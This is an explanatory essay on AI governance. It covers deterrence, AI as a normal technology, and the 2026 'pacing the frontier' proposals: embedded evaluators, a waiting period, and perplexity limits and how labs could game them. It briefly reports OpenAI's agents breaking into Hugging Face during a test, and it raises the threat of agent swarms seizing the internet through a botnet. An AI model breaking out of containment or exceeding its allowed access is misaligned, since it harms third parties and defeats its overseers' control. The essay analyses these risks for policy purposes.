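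A threat of this kind deters only if the rival believes it. Let *p* be the chance that a project will end in domination or disaster, and *w* the chance that attacking it will start a major war. If the two outcomes are equally bad, an attack makes sense only when *p* is greater than *w*. A government that puts *p* at 10% might risk a quiet cyberattack with a 1% chance of war, but not a missile strike with a 30% chance. The threat is therefore most believable when the attack is least likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better computer security could remove the lower-risk options and leave only missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

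If sabotage is secret, a lab that doesn't know it was attacked learns nothing about its rival's resolve and may try again. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it provides cover for sabotage, but it may also lead a lab to blame a foreign government for an ordinary bug.

Both governments also have to take superintelligence seriously. A president who calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax may not expect Beijing to risk a war over a training run. In the nuclear standoff, everyone knew what a nuclear explosion meant, but a training run that triggers an attack under MAIM might look from outside much like one for an ordinary chatbot, so Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to tell them apart.

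They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and better algorithms would eventually weaken it. In the meantime, a country that wanted to develop AI without fear of sabotage would have a reason to open its data centres to inspectors. Deterrence could then lead to a treaty, much as mutual vulnerability came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is the best argument for MAIM, although the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba before they signed that treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater nuclear risk.

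### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both the race and the runaway train metaphors. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" in a sense that includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, while people and institutions stay in charge.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. A lab can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange buildings and working habits around them. If AI spreads in the same way, a lead of a few months in models matters little, and a country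 gains more by using AI well than by building it first. China's AI+ Initiative rests on a similar idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate AI where people use it, so that health regulators deal with medical AI and road safety agencies with self-driving cars. They also want more resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations because they think this would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They accept that companies sometimes race to the bottom on safety but see this as a problem for regulators in each industry.

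People who fear superintelligence think comparing it with electricity is the basic mistake. An expert in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) prefers to call it "a new robot species". People would then be in the position of lions, which can't control humans because they don't understand how a rifle works.

A more specific objection is that AI can do harm before institutions such as hospitals and banks adopt it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. AI research could also avoid the usual delays in adoption, because a lab can use its own new model immediately. If that led to recursive self-improvement, slow adoption elsewhere would give much less protection.

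A defender of the normal-technology view could point out that OpenAI then tightened its containment, much as a chemical company might after a leak. That is a good reply as long as AI systems can't get around such measures. If Narayanan and Kapoor turned out to be wrong about superintelligence, their policies would still be useful, but they wouldn't be enough.

### Faults that remain

| Description | Who or what is the adversary | What counts as success | Who has to act |
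|---|---|---|---|
| A race nobody can win | AI that nobody controls, and the haste that produces it | Nobody builds superintelligence before people can control it | Governments, at home and together |
| A common threat | The same danger, and any country that cheats | Limits that each side can check | The United States and China first, then everyone else |
| Deterrence | A country that seeks dominance | No country dares to try | Armed forces and intelligence agencies |
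| A normal technology | No single one; accidents, misuse and careless firms | Useful AI spreads and institutions contain the harm | Regulators, courts and companies in each industry |

The "suicide race" removes the foreign enemy but still presents superintelligence as the finish line. Someone who hears that superintelligence could overpower every government may conclude that trying to control it is worth the gamble. Others may give up. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that Soares has stopped saving because he thinks AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. He still gives interviews about the danger, so he hasn't given up, but a less committed listener might. Noema criticises a related story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only its makers can keep people safe. Tegmark partly avoids fatalism by offering Tool AI and by predicting that Washington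 and Beijing will step in, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*.

Deterrence shares the most faults with race framing. It treats a rival state as the main threat, and it could become self-fulfilling, because a country that prepares to attack foreign data centres gives their owners a reason to hide and fortify them. It also leaves out ordinary citizens, who would have no say in a secret campaign of sabotage. A treaty treats the rival as a partner, but its terms could protect whichever country is ahead at the time of signing. The normal-technology view does not depend on an enemy and focuses most on people whom AI harms now. However, it tends towards complacency, which would be dangerous if AI began to improve itself while regulators were still drafting rules for everyday uses, such as AI in hospitals.

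The nuclear analogy causes problems when people copy nuclear institutions without checking what those institutions depended on. AI software is easy to copy, private companies build most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues the comparison is still worth making, partly because it can show what won't work for AI. The Baruch Plan is useful in that way even to someone who thinks AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon.

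People who disagree about these framings can sometimes support the same measure, such as Trump and Xi's channel for AI incidents. Someone who wants a treaty can see it as a first step towards verification. Someone who believes in deterrence can value it as a way to stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can compare it to the accident reports that airlines already file.

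## Pacing the frontier: slowing down without stopping

In 2026 the frontier labs came up with their own alternative to racing, which they call pacing. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In January the head of Anthropic thought a substantial slowdown was out of the question, but by December Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about how to measure one.

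### The July statement

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

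The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI combined the race and runaway metaphors, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that would be like a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

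The statement involved company leadership as well as staff. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the statement but also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), which the signatories had not requested.

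The wider campaign for pacing took its name from this statement. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he used the same phrase and linked to the statement's website. He wanted the industry to start slowing down, whereas the July signatories had only wanted governments to help develop the means to do so.

### What changed Amodei's mind

In January Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refuses to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He thought democracies could at most slow AI slightly, by denying their rivals chips for a few years and using the resulting lead to build it more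 carefully. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read the essay as a commitment to racing. He also supported export controls but doubted that such an adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes.

Anthropic's position had begun to shift by the summer. On 4 June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. The comparison could support either speeding up political institutions or slowing down AI development, and by September Amodei wanted both.

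In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He accepted that nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried about the same misbehaviour in more capable systems. He thought that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

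Amodei also defended his opposition to earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that researchers would have had little use for extra time in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, so he argued that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

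His position changed less than the word "untenable" suggests. In both essays he wanted democracies to use their lead to proceed more cautiously. In January he had described himself as sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. By September he was more willing to seek an agreement with Beijing, and he wanted democracies to start using their lead this way immediately.

### Three steps, and the limit that China sets

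Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step whether or not others followed.
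2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to arrange.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

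The first step matters to the other two because no lab will slow down for long on the strength of a rival's word.

Competition with China limits the second step. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, and China might then be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be as cautious as its lead allows. It also fits Anthropic's earlier position, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, that democracies "must lead" and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

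Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Epoch AI put the average American lead at seven months. The other five to seventeen months would have to come from somewhere else. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead, Chinese labs that learn from American models might slow down along with them, or the two governments could reach a deal. The third step is therefore more important to the plan than its position at the end implies.

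Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and leading on a leaderboard doesn't give a country the ability to build drones. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. That charge isn't entirely fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control, and he discusses military domination only for the case where they keep it. The complaint about the lead is harder to answer, because a plan to slow down by exactly the length of the lead requires somebody to measure it.

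### Who agreed

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). A slowdown might reduce demand for the chips Nvidia sells.

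Agreeing in public was easy, since none of these replies committed a company to a slower schedule. Martin points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell that week and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November.

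The sponsors of the strongest state AI safety laws had urged the labs to pace the frontier together nine days before Amodei's essay, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Donald Trump disagreed and still wanted to win the race. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But by the end of November, according to Amodei, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to the plan's embedded evaluators for the whole industry. An administration that wants to stay ahead can accept evaluators fairly easily, because they don't have to slow anyone down.

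### From an essay to a bill

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes and assesses much of the detail. The outline has five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
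2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, or even a lab's internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** After building a significantly more capable model, a lab waits before using it to improve later ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
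5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain thresholds of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the most original part, because it slows recursive self-improvement directly. A lab could still sell its new model to hospitals and banks during the wait, subject to the other rules, but it couldn't set the model to work on its own successor. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, and has estimated how much time different waits would buy:

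| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. The first row also makes the generous assumption that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's other gesture, delaying one large training run by six weeks, would gain only two or three days in Lifland's model, presumably because the company's researchers keep working during the delay.

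Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he doesn't think complying with it should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These positions put Amodei at odds with the companies and officials who have used the race with China to argue for federal preemption of state laws.

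### A limit measured in perplexity

Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal the same day. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

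Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. The model reads a passage, and before each word it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To calculate its perplexity, multiply together the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that did come next, take the *n*th root, and divide 1 by the result. Suppose two models have read "The" and have to predict the rest of "The train has no brakes":

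| Next word | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| train | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| has | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| no | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| brakes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

The weaker model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words, and the stronger model's to a choice between two. An agreement might say that no lab may go below a perplexity of 3 until it has shown certain safeguards. Perplexity presumably appeals partly because it is a single number that an evaluator can calculate without deciding which skills count as dangerous.

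Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes a model capable, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

A lab could cheat by mixing the stronger model's predictions half and half with random guesses among 100,000 words. Each probability of 1/2 would drop to just over 1/4, so perplexity would rise from 2 to almost 4, and the model would pass. But it would still rank the possible words in the same order, and the lab could remove the random guesses after the test. A lab could also change how its model divides up text. If the weaker model treated the same four words as two long chunks, with the same overall probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4.

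Rules could deal with both tricks. Evaluators could measure perplexity per letter instead of per chunk, and embedded evaluators could check that they were testing the model the lab really uses. Kaplan's other objections are more serious because they apply even if everyone is honest. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the limit would have a reason to focus on reinforcement learning, and its model could become far more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI partly paused reinforcement learning in August because of safety concerns.

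Labs could base a limit on perplexity combined with tests of hacking or AI research. That would revive the arguments about which skills matter, which a single number was supposed to avoid. Still, two fierce competitors were now exchanging data about how to limit themselves, which had seemed unlikely in January.

### Whether pacing replaces the race

"Pacing" is itself a racing term. After a crash in some kinds of motor racing, a pace car leads the field at reduced speed, and the drivers keep their places until it pulls off. Amodei similarly writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In Entman's terms, the problem has shifted from a rival to excessive speed, but the rival still limits how far anyone can apply the remedy.

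Some supporters like pacing for this reason. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Scott Alexander argued that a modest law now might prevent a panicked one after a disaster. Critics dislike pacing for much the same reason. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

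Competition between companies remains too. In his November essay, Amodei explains how he thinks a race to the top works. When people turn down other labs to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those labs why, and he says the labs then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to a standard of safety that is still "woefully inadequate".

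Pacing thus mostly leaves the race in place and regulates it. That may be an advantage in Washington, where someone who wants to beat China can support a speed limit that protects the American lead. But pacing shares a familiar weakness of race framing, because exaggerating how close China is can still shorten the time for caution.

### Who sets the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is sincere but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf mainly objects that the AI industry would be designing its own supervision, on terms that suit Anthropic.

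Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the law requires banks to admit supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Pay is another difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff might soon apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers paid the difference, the evaluator would depend on the people under evaluation. Karpf thinks the result could resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

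Amodei's proposed law would solve part of this. If every lab had to admit evaluators, Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient, and a government with the power to block models could act on the evaluators' findings. The law wouldn't by itself solve the problem of pay, but a public agency might do so by collecting a levy from the labs and distributing the money.

American antitrust law raises a different problem, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back what they sell, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering could endanger the public. A lab can lawfully copy a rival's evaluators on its own, as Altman promised to do, but an agreement among labs to cap the capability of their models,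 as OpenAI proposed, is legally much riskier without government backing.

The labs have asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing prices or how to keep competitors out. Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because if Congress imposed a waiting period on every frontier lab, the labs would not need to agree on one among themselves.

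*Is AI really getting out of control?* (Chatham House, 2026) takes up a related worry, that pacing could entrench the leading firms. The effect depends on how the pacing is designed. Evaluators and audits cost a small lab a larger share of its budget than they cost a big one, which helps the leaders. An equal waiting period tends to preserve the existing order, as the pace car does. But a fixed limit on capability hurts the leaders most, because they have to stop at it while everyone else catches up. OpenAI's proposal might therefore entrench the big labs less than Amodei's speed limit would, at least until the leaders showed they had the safeguards needed to move past the limit.

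### Whether it would be slow enough

Campaigners for a pause want much more than this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Under Amodei's plan, a lab that satisfied the regulators could carry on towards superintelligence without that support or consensus. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely.

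Lifland welcomes the waiting period, the evaluators and the power to block models, but thinks they fall far short. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that careful companies and sensible laws can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland doubts that researchers are anywhere near knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and expects them to need many years. If Amodei is right, America might gain much of the time it needs from its own lead and tighter chip controls. But no plausible American lead is as long as Lifland expects researchers to need, so if he is right, the time has to come from a deal with China.

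Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to what Amodei recommends now.
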